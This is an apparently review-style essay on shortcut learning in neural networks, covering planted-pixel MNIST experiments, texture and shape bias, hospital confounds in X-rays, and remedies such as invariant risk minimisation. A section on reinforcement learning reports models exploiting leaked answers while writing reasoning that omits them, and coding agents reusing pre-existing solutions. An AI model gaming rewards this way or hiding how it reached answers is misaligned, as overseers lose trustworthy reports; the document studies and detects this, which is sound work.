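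In this case the digit was the simpler feature. Networks relied on it at intermediate training sizes, then switched to the watermark and colour when they had more data. The new rule would fail on images with unfamiliar watermarks, so the extra data made the networks less robust. A bias towards simple rules had protected them until there was enough data to make the complicated rule worthwhile.

Marty and colleagues conclude that robustness can require a training set that is neither too small nor too large, and that limiting the data can act as regularization. This finding would be hard to use in practice. Someone who didn't know about the watermark couldn't tell where the useful range ended, since accuracy on images from the training source would keep improving beyond it.

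When the experiments were repeated with different levels of label noise and colour reliability and different numbers of watermark patterns, the training sizes at which the theory predicted a switch had a correlation of 0.976 with those at which networks actually switched. This is good evidence for the account, although it comes from small fully connected networks and features chosen to be easy to separate. The theory predicted abrupt switches, but the networks shifted gradually and used some of both features in between.

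One result from the pixel experiments is harder to explain by a preference for simple rules. Dragutinović and colleagues' network, trained with SGD, relied mainly on the digit even though the pixel always indicated the correct label. A list of ten pixel positions looks much shorter than any description of handwriting. A preference for simple rules can explain this result only if the digit was easier for that network to learn, which nobody has measured with prequential coding.

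The other result concerns networks that have already learned the core feature. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining can shorten the description of a robust rule by teaching the network part of the rule in advance. Yet Malhotra and colleagues' VGG-16 lost its ability to classify ordinary photographs when they continued training it on images with a label-cue pixel. Description length can explain why the network started using the pixel, since its object rule still made errors, but not why it lost the object rule, which it could have kept with no extra bits.

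### Whether the preference or the data is at fault

A defender of Occam's razor can reply that the data caused the failure. When the pixel always matches the digit, the labels give no basis for choosing between them, so every learner needs some other way to choose.

Preferring complicated rules wouldn't solve this. For every description of 100 bits there are 2^10,000 descriptions of 10,100 bits, and most rules that long have nothing to do with handwriting. Some would memorise the training images, and others would combine the pixel with irrelevant details. A learner that rejected the pixel rule for being too simple would still be very unlikely to learn a rule based on the digit.

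This defence seems right, but it implies that simplicity doesn't provide robustness. The missing information has to come from different data or from knowledge about the task. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) proposes using people's knowledge of how hard a problem is, which they often have. Evolution took millions of years to solve some of the problems that machine learning researchers study, and engineers have worked on them for decades. A trivial solution to such a problem is therefore more likely to exploit a superficial feature than to be correct.

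The paper still treats Occam's razor as sensible in general. Its argument gives a reason to distrust a classifier that reads handwriting from ten pixel positions, but doesn't show how to find the right replacement. The argument could also mislead someone who overestimates a task's difficulty, since some problems do have simple solutions.

### The choice of description language

Another defence is that the pixel rule is short only in some description languages. If the basic terms are pixel coordinates, the pixel rule takes 100 bits and a description of handwriting takes far more. If the basic terms are pen strokes, a 3 may be easier to describe than a single pixel. Similarly, Malhotra and colleagues' Gabor filters made edges easy for the network to use and a single pixel hard to use.

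The lengths of the shortest programs for the same rule in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other. That constant matters little when the programs are very long. But a translator could easily be longer than the 10,000 bits that separate the two rules in the example, so changing the language could change which rule is simpler.

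The defence is correct, but it makes simplicity less useful as a guide. To choose a language in which the robust rule is short, someone must already know roughly which features matter. People know something about which features matter in pictures of objects, and designers can build that knowledge into a network, but they may not have such knowledge for an unfamiliar kind of data.

Description length may also be the wrong measure of simplicity for neural networks. *Simple versus Short*, a forum post on the mathematics of Bayesian learning, argues that the simplicity preference in that theory involves more than short descriptions. Of two equally long and accurate programs, it can favour the one that still gives the right output when the computer misreads part of the program's code. The post notes that nobody knows whether ordinary network training has this preference. Even if it does, tolerating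 errors in a program's code is different from tolerating a missing pixel in its input. A pixel rule that stored three copies of its list and took a majority vote would still fail on ordinary digits.

### Several sources of images

The simplest rule can be the one that uses the core feature if the training images come from several sources with different cues. Suppose each source has its own list of ten positions, and each picture shows which source it came from. A rule based on the pixel needs about 100 bits for every source, while the length of the digit rule stays the same. If the digit rule takes 10,100 bits, it is shorter once there are 102 sources.

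It would win much sooner if the images didn't reveal their source. The same pixel position might then mean 3 in one source and 7 in another, so the pixel rule would have excess label loss on every image. Marty and colleagues' results agree with the first part of this reasoning. When they gave each group more watermark patterns, the networks needed more data before they stopped relying on the digit.

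Training on many sources gives the strongest case for using simplicity as a guide to robustness, because the short rule is then the one that works everywhere. But this depends on the cue varying between sources while the core feature stays the same. If every source put each class's pixel in the same place, the shortest rule for 1,000 sources would be the same list of ten positions as for one.

### Where a simplicity bias helps

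There is good evidence that a preference for simplicity helps networks on images from the training source. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained networks on functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. They used 64 of the 128 possible input combinations for training and the other 64 for testing.

About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any set of 64 training answers. A learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on the test inputs. Ordinary networks did much better when the target function was simple.

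Mingard and colleagues explain this by looking at networks with random weights. With each extra bit of complexity, the number of possible functions roughly doubles, but the probability that a random network computes any particular one roughly halves. These effects cancel, so the total probability is about the same at each level of complexity, even though there are many more complex functions than simple ones.

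To test the explanation, they weakened the bias by giving the networks a wider spread of initial weights. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average one, but this was too little to offset the number of complex functions. The networks then generalised much worse on simple targets. Networks with a wider spread of initial weights also made more errors on new images from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

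None of these experiments included a cue that changed between training and testing, so they don't show whether a bias toward simplicity makes networks more robust. Their results do suggest that a network without this bias would probably fail on digits both with and without the pixel. Mingard and colleagues also warn that too strong a bias can make complex functions hard to learn.

### Tasks that need a different bias

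In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which networks do better with less simplicity bias. They changed the activation function, which transforms the output of each unit and is usually a ReLU. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve accuracy on validation data. They repeated this with new initial weights each time so that the learned function would also work in later networks.

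Learning the activation function brought little improvement for image classification on four standard datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended with a function very similar to the GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. But when the same networks had to predict the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a 7, the learned functions improved accuracy and produced more complex solutions. They also helped on tabular data, and networks that used them learned modular addition about ten times as fast.

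Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias is close to ideal for image classification but not for every task. Their conclusion about images applies when the test images come from the same source as the training images. In the same paper, they trained a ReLU network on images that paired a digit with a photograph, as in Shah and colleagues' MNIST-CIFAR dataset. This network too relied on the digits, and it did no better than chance when only the photographs were informative. The bias suited each dataset separately, but it was a disadvantage when the goal was for the network to use the photographs.

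Changing only the activation function could shift the network towards either half of the picture. This is good evidence that the preference comes partly from the architecture and is not inevitable under gradient training. But the search for each function used validation pictures in which only the desired half predicted the label, so someone first had to decide which feature the network should use. Even after the shift towards the photographs, accuracy on them stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone, and with enough training the network again relied mainly on the digits.

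*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also treats the effect of simplicity bias as varying with the kind of image task.

### A theorem that covers a different kind of cue

*Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a network that minimises its training loss must stay sensitive to a nuisance feature, meaning one that people would like it to ignore. Those conditions exclude the planted pixel, so the theorem does not show that reliance on that cue is unavoidable.

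In the theorem's model, the label is a number:

*label = signal + ρ × nuisance + noise*.

The signal and the nuisance are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The most accurate prediction is the signal plus ρ times the nuisance, and ignoring the nuisance raises the mean squared error by ρ².

Rajput divides the network into an encoder, which turns the input into an internal representation, and a decoder, which turns the representation into a prediction. Let *L* be the fastest rate at which the decoder's output can change as the representation changes. The prediction must change with the nuisance at a rate of ρ, so the representation must change with it at an average rate of at least ρ/*L*. Adding small random noise with variance σ² to each input therefore produces an average squared change in the representation of at least about σ²ρ²/*L*².

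The theorem requires the nuisance to provide information about the label that the signal doesn't, and the planted pixel provides almost no such information. The theorem also assumes a numerical label and a squared-error loss. An extension covers cross-entropy, but its lower limit depends on how much information the nuisance adds, and Rajput describes it as a scaling argument rather than a precise bound.

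The role of *L* is another reason for caution. A network could make its internal representation ten times smaller and have the decoder multiply it by ten. Its predictions would stay the same, but *L* would be ten times larger and the lower limit on the encoder's sensitivity would fall by a factor of 100. The limit therefore describes the representation, and can differ greatly between two networks that classify every picture alike. In one of Rajput's experiments on CIFAR-10, *L* was about 1.40 both with ordinary training and with an added penalty on changes in the representation, so it didn't explain the differences between those networks. The theoretical limits in that experiment were looser than the measured values by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

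The theorem also concerns sensitivity to the nuisance, while Jacobsen and colleagues' networks responded too little to the digit. Rajput's model is closer to Marty and colleagues' second experiment, where flipped labels could be determined from the watermark and colour but not from the digit.

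## Shortcuts in natural images, medicine and language models

Cues in real data are usually less reliable than a planted pixel, and several often overlap, so removing one may leave others that still predict the label. Most current models also start a new task with features learned in earlier training. These differences make it harder to tell whether a model relies on a particular cue.

### Texture and shape in photographs

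An animal's fur or skin can reveal its class even without its outline. Networks limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among their top five answers for 70% of ImageNet photographs. Texture is therefore a strong but imperfect predictor of class.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another, to make images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted 1,280 of these images into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 77.9% of ResNet-50's matched the texture, while 95.9% of people's matched the shape.

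They also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a top-five accuracy of 92.9% on the original photographs and 16.4% on the repainted ones. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs reached 79.0% on them, so they still contained enough information to classify most objects.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute many researchers' conclusion that convolutional networks have a built-in preference for texture. They weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks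 up smaller parts. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

| | Texture smoothed | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images and text | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |
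| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. But by the paper's own measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. The 80% and 28% therefore don't show how the network would perform after losing equal amounts of each. A ResNet-50 had also classified most of the pictures very confidently, so they may have been easier than usual.

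In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kayyam (2026) argues that the texture bias is real and comes from the architecture. Convolutional filters respond to small regions, and pooling merges neighbouring responses, which discards the exact positions that define an outline. In Kayyam's experiment, every training square had stripes and every training circle had dots, so either feature was enough to predict the label. When the textures were swapped, the networks classified by texture. They also did better when given only texture than when given only shape.

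This supports the claim of a texture preference more than the claim about its cause. A plain fully connected network and a vision transformer also did better with texture alone, although the first has no convolutional filters. Geirhos and colleagues changed the preference without changing the architecture. Training ResNet-50 on repainted photographs raised its share of shape answers from 22% to 81% in their test with conflicting features. Kayyam replies that the bias returns when the data shift, because such training changes behaviour but leaves the underlying mechanism intact, though the experiment with squares and circles doesn't test this.

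The features a network relies on also depend on the type of data. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relied more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images than when trained on ordinary photographs, and that it relied heavily on colour for several medical datasets. These features aren't necessarily shortcuts, because texture is a reasonable way to recognise a field from above and colour can be important in diagnosing a skin condition.

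### Why conflict tests and removal tests can disagree

Conflict tests and removal tests measure different things, as they did with the misplaced and missing pixels. A network that gives texture slightly more weight than shape will call a cat with elephant skin an elephant, but it may still recognise an ordinary cat by its shape after a filter removes the texture.

The images can also affect the result. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, which gives the network more texture to use. It can also carry over parts of outlines. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed people images from the 2018 test. The participants agreed fairly well about the shapes (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less about the textures (0.29).

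The measured preference for shape or texture also depends on scoring. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks, on average, assigned the shape class to 4% of these images and the texture class to 21% when all their usual labels were allowed. With a restricted set of labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Shape's share of the correct answers was therefore about 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted set, for the same networks and images. This share also doesn't show how well a network uses either feature, since scores of 8% and 2% give the same share as 80% and 20%.

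Kim and colleagues made separate shape and texture images that people could recognise more consistently. Convolutional networks averaged 46% on shape and 63% on texture. The shape and texture images came from different classes, so the scores measure how well networks recognise each feature, not which one they would rely on when the two conflict. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) directly measures the use of overall shape and calls the choice between shape and texture artificial.

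Both sides of the dispute can therefore be partly right. Networks with basic training often follow texture when it contradicts shape, but they can still classify many pictures after a filter weakens the texture.

### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

In medicine, a cue unrelated to the disease can still predict the diagnosis well. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test whether networks trained at some hospitals worked at others. According to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, performance varied substantially between hospital systems.

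When a disease is more common at one hospital than another, the hospital itself can become a cue. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and pneumonia appears in 30% of the first hospital's images and 2% of the second's. A model that only recognises the hospital can give every image from the first a higher pneumonia score.

Researchers often measure such models by AUROC, the probability that a random image with the disease gets a higher score than a random image without it, counting ties as half. In this example, predicting from the hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.76 on the combined data, so the model looks moderately useful even though the cue is wrong for many patients. Within either hospital, the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

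In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined which parts of an image influence a network's output. They found that recent COVID-19 detectors relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease, and failed when tested at new hospitals. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* gives text markers and artefacts at the image border as examples of these factors.

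DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on images from outside the training hospitals isn't enough. If another hospital uses similar markers for similar patients, a detector that relies on them may do well there too.

Other documented cues include the maker of an MRI scanner and surgical ink on photographs of skin, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025). It notes that networks can also use signals in medical images that people can't see, so visual inspection can't find every cue.

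Changing the scanner can greatly reduce performance even when nobody has identified a shortcut. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* tested networks that grade abnormal cells in tissue samples. It measured the F1 score, which falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. For a network that used colour images, a different scanner lowered F1 from 0.71 to 0.39 for moderate abnormality and from 0.44 to 0.14 for severe abnormality.

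On the new scanner, two networks that used one type of greyscale image scored 0.37 and 0.45 for severe abnormality. The colour network may therefore have depended partly on the first scanner's colours. But the greyscale networks also had different architectures, so colour may not explain the whole difference.

### Chest drains and the difficulty of measuring reliance

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A model that recognises drains will find many patients who are already being treated, but may miss those who still need a diagnosis. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network with an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without.

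They tested MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and reports. They kept its image network fixed and trained simple classifiers on its internal features. The final classifier had an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a gap of 0.028 rather than 0.170.

MedCLIP may still rely heavily on drains despite the smaller gap. Pedersen and colleagues labelled drains in patients with and without a pneumothorax. If each AUROC compares only images with the same drain status, a model that recognised only drains would score 0.5 in both groups, with no gap. In that case, the scores of 0.840 and 0.812 would show that the classifier used something besides drains, but not how much the drains affected its answers.

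The drain labels are also unreliable. A network generated the labels for patients without a pneumothorax, and when Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images, they found drains in three labelled "no drain". According to the labels, drains appear in 63% of the test images with a pneumothorax and 46% of those without. If those figures were correct, a drain would be a weak cue on its own.

Editing an X-ray tests for shortcuts more directly, much like erasing the pixel from a digit. *RoentMod* (2025) describes an image generator that adds or removes a medical finding and is designed to leave the rest of the image unchanged. If adding one disease changes a model's score for another, the model may be using the first as a cue for the second. Tests with these images indicated that current models for diagnosing several diseases may use such shortcuts. The edits must be precise, because a generator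 that also changes image noise could introduce a new cue.

### Word overlap and unsupported answers in language models

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence implies another. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested whether models answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This rule often works in ordinary training data, but it fails on pairs such as "The lawyer who thanked the judge left" and "The judge left", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Models such as BERT, a widely used language model at the time, did well on the standard test set but far worse than guessing on many pairs where the rule gave the wrong answer.

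Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, gave six language models 1,360 scenarios about cause and effect to test for a less obvious shortcut, treating a correlation as evidence of a cause. They report that GPT-3.5 Turbo did this in 17.3% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7.7% and GPT-5.2 in 3.7%.

These rates are almost exactly the models' overall error rates. GPT-5.2, for instance, had an accuracy of 96.3%, so its overall error rate was 3.7%. The figures therefore show that GPT-5.2 made mistakes less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not how many of those mistakes the shortcut caused. The wording of the prompt may matter as much as the model, since the rate for Llama 3.3 fell from 15.1% to 3.8% in a larger test with updated prompts.

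A model can also reach a correct answer by a method the question was not meant to reward. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that replaced an essential step with guessing, searching or an incomplete check. They found this in 2.2% of solutions for common problems, 28.3% for Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers counted as correct came from such solutions.

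As with the pixel rule, a score based only on the final answer can't distinguish these solutions from the intended method, although they don't necessarily rely on a cue in the question. Without the flagged solutions, GPT-5.5's score fell from 48.1% to 38.0% and Kimi-K3's from 46.9% to 41.7%, which reversed their ranking.

But a difference of 3.7 points is small for this method, because the automatic judge agreed with human experts on only about three quarters of solutions. It missed 39% of the solutions that experts flagged, so Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. However, the judge also flagged many solutions that the experts accepted. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled, so the judge's overall rate was 32.4%, compared with the experts' 35.2%.

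The method a question was meant to reward can also be unclear. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimated their size, searched nearby numbers and found the right six. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model didn't derive the answer. But every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so checking that the six primes multiply to the given product proves that the answer is right.

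On a set of difficult mathematics problems, they also told models to avoid shortcuts and to give no answer if they couldn't derive one. Accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and correct answers that the judge accepted fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. The instruction removed many unsupported answers, but nearly half of the lost accuracy came from solutions without a flagged shortcut.

### Answers leaked during reinforcement learning

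A prompt that contains the answer is a closer counterpart to the planted pixel. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a language model writes a solution, and a program gives a reward if the final answer is correct. Training then makes solutions like the rewarded ones more likely. Like cross-entropy, the reward doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that models could use hints of this kind while writing plausible reasoning that didn't mention them. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) made the hint less obvious by giving a mathematics problem an ID number that matched its correct answer.

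Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, used the same setup to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They also trained it on programming problems whose prompts contained a solution. To test whether the model depended on the leak, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model still solved the problem.

| Training | Maths, correct leak | Maths, still correct with a wrong leak | Code, correct leak | Code, still correct with a wrong leak |
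|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaks | – | 48.4% | – | 36.5% |
| With leaks, early in training | 42.0% | 30.5% | 49.5% | 19.6% |
| With leaks, full training | 67.9% | 5.7% | 81.9% | 16.2% |

In mathematics, the share of responses that depended on the leak reached 92% after 20 training steps. For code, it reached 81% after 300 steps. On the final mathematics test, about 62 of every 68 answers that were correct with the leak became wrong when the leak was wrong, which is about the same share as the 92% measured in training.

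A wrong ID is like a misplaced pixel, so the 5.7% doesn't measure how well the model would do with no ID. Wang, Joshi and colleagues report that their model also failed when they removed the ID. The model therefore depended on the leak and wasn't just misled by wrong IDs.

Earlier training didn't prevent this. Partway through training with leaks, the mathematics model could still solve 30.5% of the problems when the ID was wrong, but this fell to 5.7% as training continued. Image networks similarly lost their ability to recognise objects after training with a planted pixel. In MNIST, however, either the digit or the pixel alone was enough to classify nearly every picture. This small model couldn't solve many of the mathematics problems, so copying the answer earned more reward than trying to solve them.

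Wang, Joshi and colleagues also varied how easily a larger version of the model could use the leak. They replaced a direct answer such as 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3, and made some calculations longer. The leak was just as reliable, but the model took more training steps to exploit it, as one would expect if availability matters. The reward still ended up close to its maximum for every version.

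In another experiment, only about 25% of the training problems had a leak, all from a single source of Olympiad problems, and the model still learned to use the leak when it was present. This resembles a classifier that uses the pixel when it is there and the digit otherwise. A test on problems without leaks could miss the model's use of leaks.

The written reasoning often looked normal, so reading it was an unreliable way to find the shortcut. Wang, Joshi and colleagues cut the reasoning short at different points and made the model answer immediately. If it could already give the rewarded answer near the beginning, the rest of the reasoning had probably contributed little. On mathematics problems, this method reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 for detecting use of the leak, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger language model that read the full reasoning. On code, the method scored about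 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. The method doesn't require knowing what the leak is, but a model could also reach the answer early because the problem is easy.

Similar leaks occur by accident. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes training coding agents, language models that can run commands and edit files. Some agents found that installed packages, saved copies or old build folders already contained the code they were supposed to write. In one early training run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts in an environment called CodeWorld, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

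An attempt that used a leak was therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. Leaks were less reliable than a planted pixel, and the agents had to search for them, but training still rewarded their use. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files against tampering.

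## Methods for making a model use more than the cue

If a cue matches the label in every training example, the data can't show which feature people intended the model to use, so a remedy has to add either an assumption or information. Independence cross-entropy, margin control and fixed Gabor filters add assumptions about what a good network looks like. Most other methods add information, such as images in which the cue is wrong or labels that identify each image's source.

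### What the training data cannot settle

The problem remains when the cue is sometimes wrong. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two features and a label, each either 0 or 1. Half the data comes from each of two sources, but the source isn't recorded. Overall, feature A matches the label 75% of the time and feature B 85%.

A may be the stable feature, matching the label 75% of the time in both sources, while B matches it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. Or B may be stable at 85%, while A matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. The pooled data are the same in either case, with both features matching the label in 63.75% of examples, only B in 21.25%, only A in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%.

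A learner that sees only the pooled data will therefore learn the same rule in both cases, and the rule will be wrong in at least one of them. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any such mixture, a different process with different stable features could have produced the same data.

### Changing the training images

The most direct remedy for the planted pixel is to choose its position at random from the ten options in each training picture. The position is then unrelated to the class, so the network can lower the loss only by using the digit. Deleting the pixel from some pictures is a weaker remedy because the network can still rely on it in the others.

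Both changes require knowing what the cue is. Augmentation requires less knowledge, but it still relies on certain changes leaving the label the same. For example, blanking the outermost rows and columns of every MNIST picture would delete the pixel and barely alter the digits, but it would leave a background texture in place.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports how accuracy on Waterbirds, whose images combine a cut-out bird with a background photograph, changes with how often the background matches the bird in training. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird type and background. A ResNet-50 scored 38.4% when the background always matched, 73.8% when it matched in 95% of training images and 91.9% when it matched in half.

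If the data already contain exceptions, discarding other images can have a similar effect. The standard Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, and the smallest of its four groups has 56. A balanced subset therefore has 224 images, yet Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for ordinary training on such subsets. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet probably makes this possible.

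*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) selects a tenth of the training images and then uses ordinary training. It reports a 10.44% improvement in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On a version of MNIST where colour matched the label 99.5% of the time, its method beat the next best by more than 11%. Selecting images would not help with shiftMNIST, because the cue matches the label in every training image.

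### When more imbalance helped

Balancing the data isn't always best. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to classify the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 as odd or even. The cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often the cue matched the label in the 16,384 training examples, then tested the transformers on 2,048 lists where the cue was always wrong.

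A run counted as a success if the network got all 2,048 right at any of the checks made every 100 epochs. The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

| Network | Cue right in 50% | Cue right in 70% | Cue right in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Two layers, one attention head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

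Chou and Hoang's explanation is that the network quickly learns the cue, so the examples that match it have almost no loss and the gradient comes mostly from the exceptions. They call this shortcut saturation. In the two-layer, two-head network, the gradient from the exceptions was about 17 times as large as the gradient from the other examples at 90%, and about equal to it at 50%. They suggest that a second layer lets the network learn the sum while the first still represents the cue.

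This is the gradient starvation described earlier, but here enough examples contradict the cue that the effect helps the network. If the cue is right in every example, saturation leaves no gradient, so the effect can't help.

The cue carries no information at 50%, so the networks that failed there failed to learn the sum rather than relying on a shortcut. In an easier version with numbers from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in all ten runs at 50%. Imbalance may therefore help mainly when the core feature is too hard for the network to learn directly.

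With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs reached a perfect score at 90%, but 15 of them later lost it. A one-layer network did better than any two-layer one when the task was to find the remainder after dividing the sum by 3 and the cue was the largest number's remainder. Chou and Hoang did not test methods that reweight groups, so their results don't show that those methods are worse than leaving the data unbalanced.

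### Comparing several environments

Knowing the source of each example can settle cases like that of features A and B. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call each source an environment and look for an internal representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. A cue whose reliability varies between environments fails this test because the best classifier would rely on it more in some environments than in others.

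Checking this condition exactly is expensive, so the practical version multiplies the network's output by a dummy number *w*, fixed at 1. It minimises the sum, over all environments, of

*loss + λ × (slope of the loss with respect to w)²*.

If making the outputs larger or smaller would lower the loss in some environment, the slope of the loss there isn't zero, and training adds a penalty. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

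Arjovsky and colleagues tested their method on a two-class version of MNIST, with digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. They flipped a random quarter of the labels, so shape matched the label 75% of the time in every environment. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched these labels 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

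A network that uses only colour is right 85% of the time over the two training environments together, so its best logit is ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. A larger logit would be better in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time, and a smaller one would be better where it is right 80% of the time. The slopes in these environments are −0.087 and 0.087, and their squares add up to a penalty of 0.015. A network that uses only shape has the same best logit, 1.10, in both environments, so its penalty is zero. Its loss, summed over both environments, is 0.28 higher than the colour network's, so it becomes the better choice once λ is above about 19.

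Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test. Invariant risk minimisation reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.0% in the test, so invariant risk minimisation recovered most of the accuracy that shape could provide.

Later studies found invariant risk minimization less dependable. *Fishr* (2021) reports that a random search over 50 trials chose the settings for this experiment, including a λ of about 91,000. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the features' roles, making colour the stable one, and found that the practical version failed most clearly in that case. The method worked well when Lin and colleagues made a similar swap, so its success seems to depend on details of the setup.

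*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to another coloured MNIST and found it no better than ordinary training, although training on greyscale images worked perfectly. In one test, each class had a single fixed colour within each environment. If the two classes never shared a colour, then colour predicted the label perfectly in every environment, and the failure is unsurprising.

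The planted pixel raises the same problem. If two environments both use the original ten positions, a network that scores the correct class confidently has almost no slope in either, whether it reads the pixel or the digit. In the two-class formula, a correct logit of 8 gives a slope of only −0.0027. A network that has memorised its training images also escapes the penalty, and Lin and colleagues cite work that attributes the method's weak results with large networks mainly to overfitting.

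If the cue's position for each digit differs between environments, ordinary training already encourages the model to use the digit itself. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly acknowledge that when one rule can be right in every environment, minimising the ordinary training error may find it, although this could take data from many environments.

### Guessing the environments

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) describes a method meant to work without source labels. The method first trains a reference model, then divides the examples into groups so that the model's predictions are as inconsistent as possible between them. Invariant learning on those groups should then discard whatever the reference model used. The division is sharpest when the reference model relies only on the cue.

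Lin and colleagues tested this on the original coloured MNIST and on a version in which colour was stable and shape was the cue. They also tested Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to examples that a biased network gets wrong. The table gives accuracy after the cue's reliability changed.

| Training method | Source labels | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
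| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Stable feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Environment inference worked as well as real source labels when shape was stable. But it also discarded colour when colour was the right feature, because ordinary training relies mostly on colour in both versions of the dataset. Its success on the original dataset depended on assuming that the feature a network learns most readily is the cue. Lin and colleagues instead propose inferring environments from extra information, such as when or where each example was collected.

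### Training for the worst group

Labels for the cue itself are more specific than labels for the source. In 2019, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which uses cue labels to divide the training data into groups by class and cue. It tries to minimise the loss of the worst-performing group by repeatedly raising the weight of high-loss groups during training.

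Just Train Twice needs fewer cue labels because it uses them only on a validation set, to choose its settings. It trains one network normally, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples that the first misclassified.

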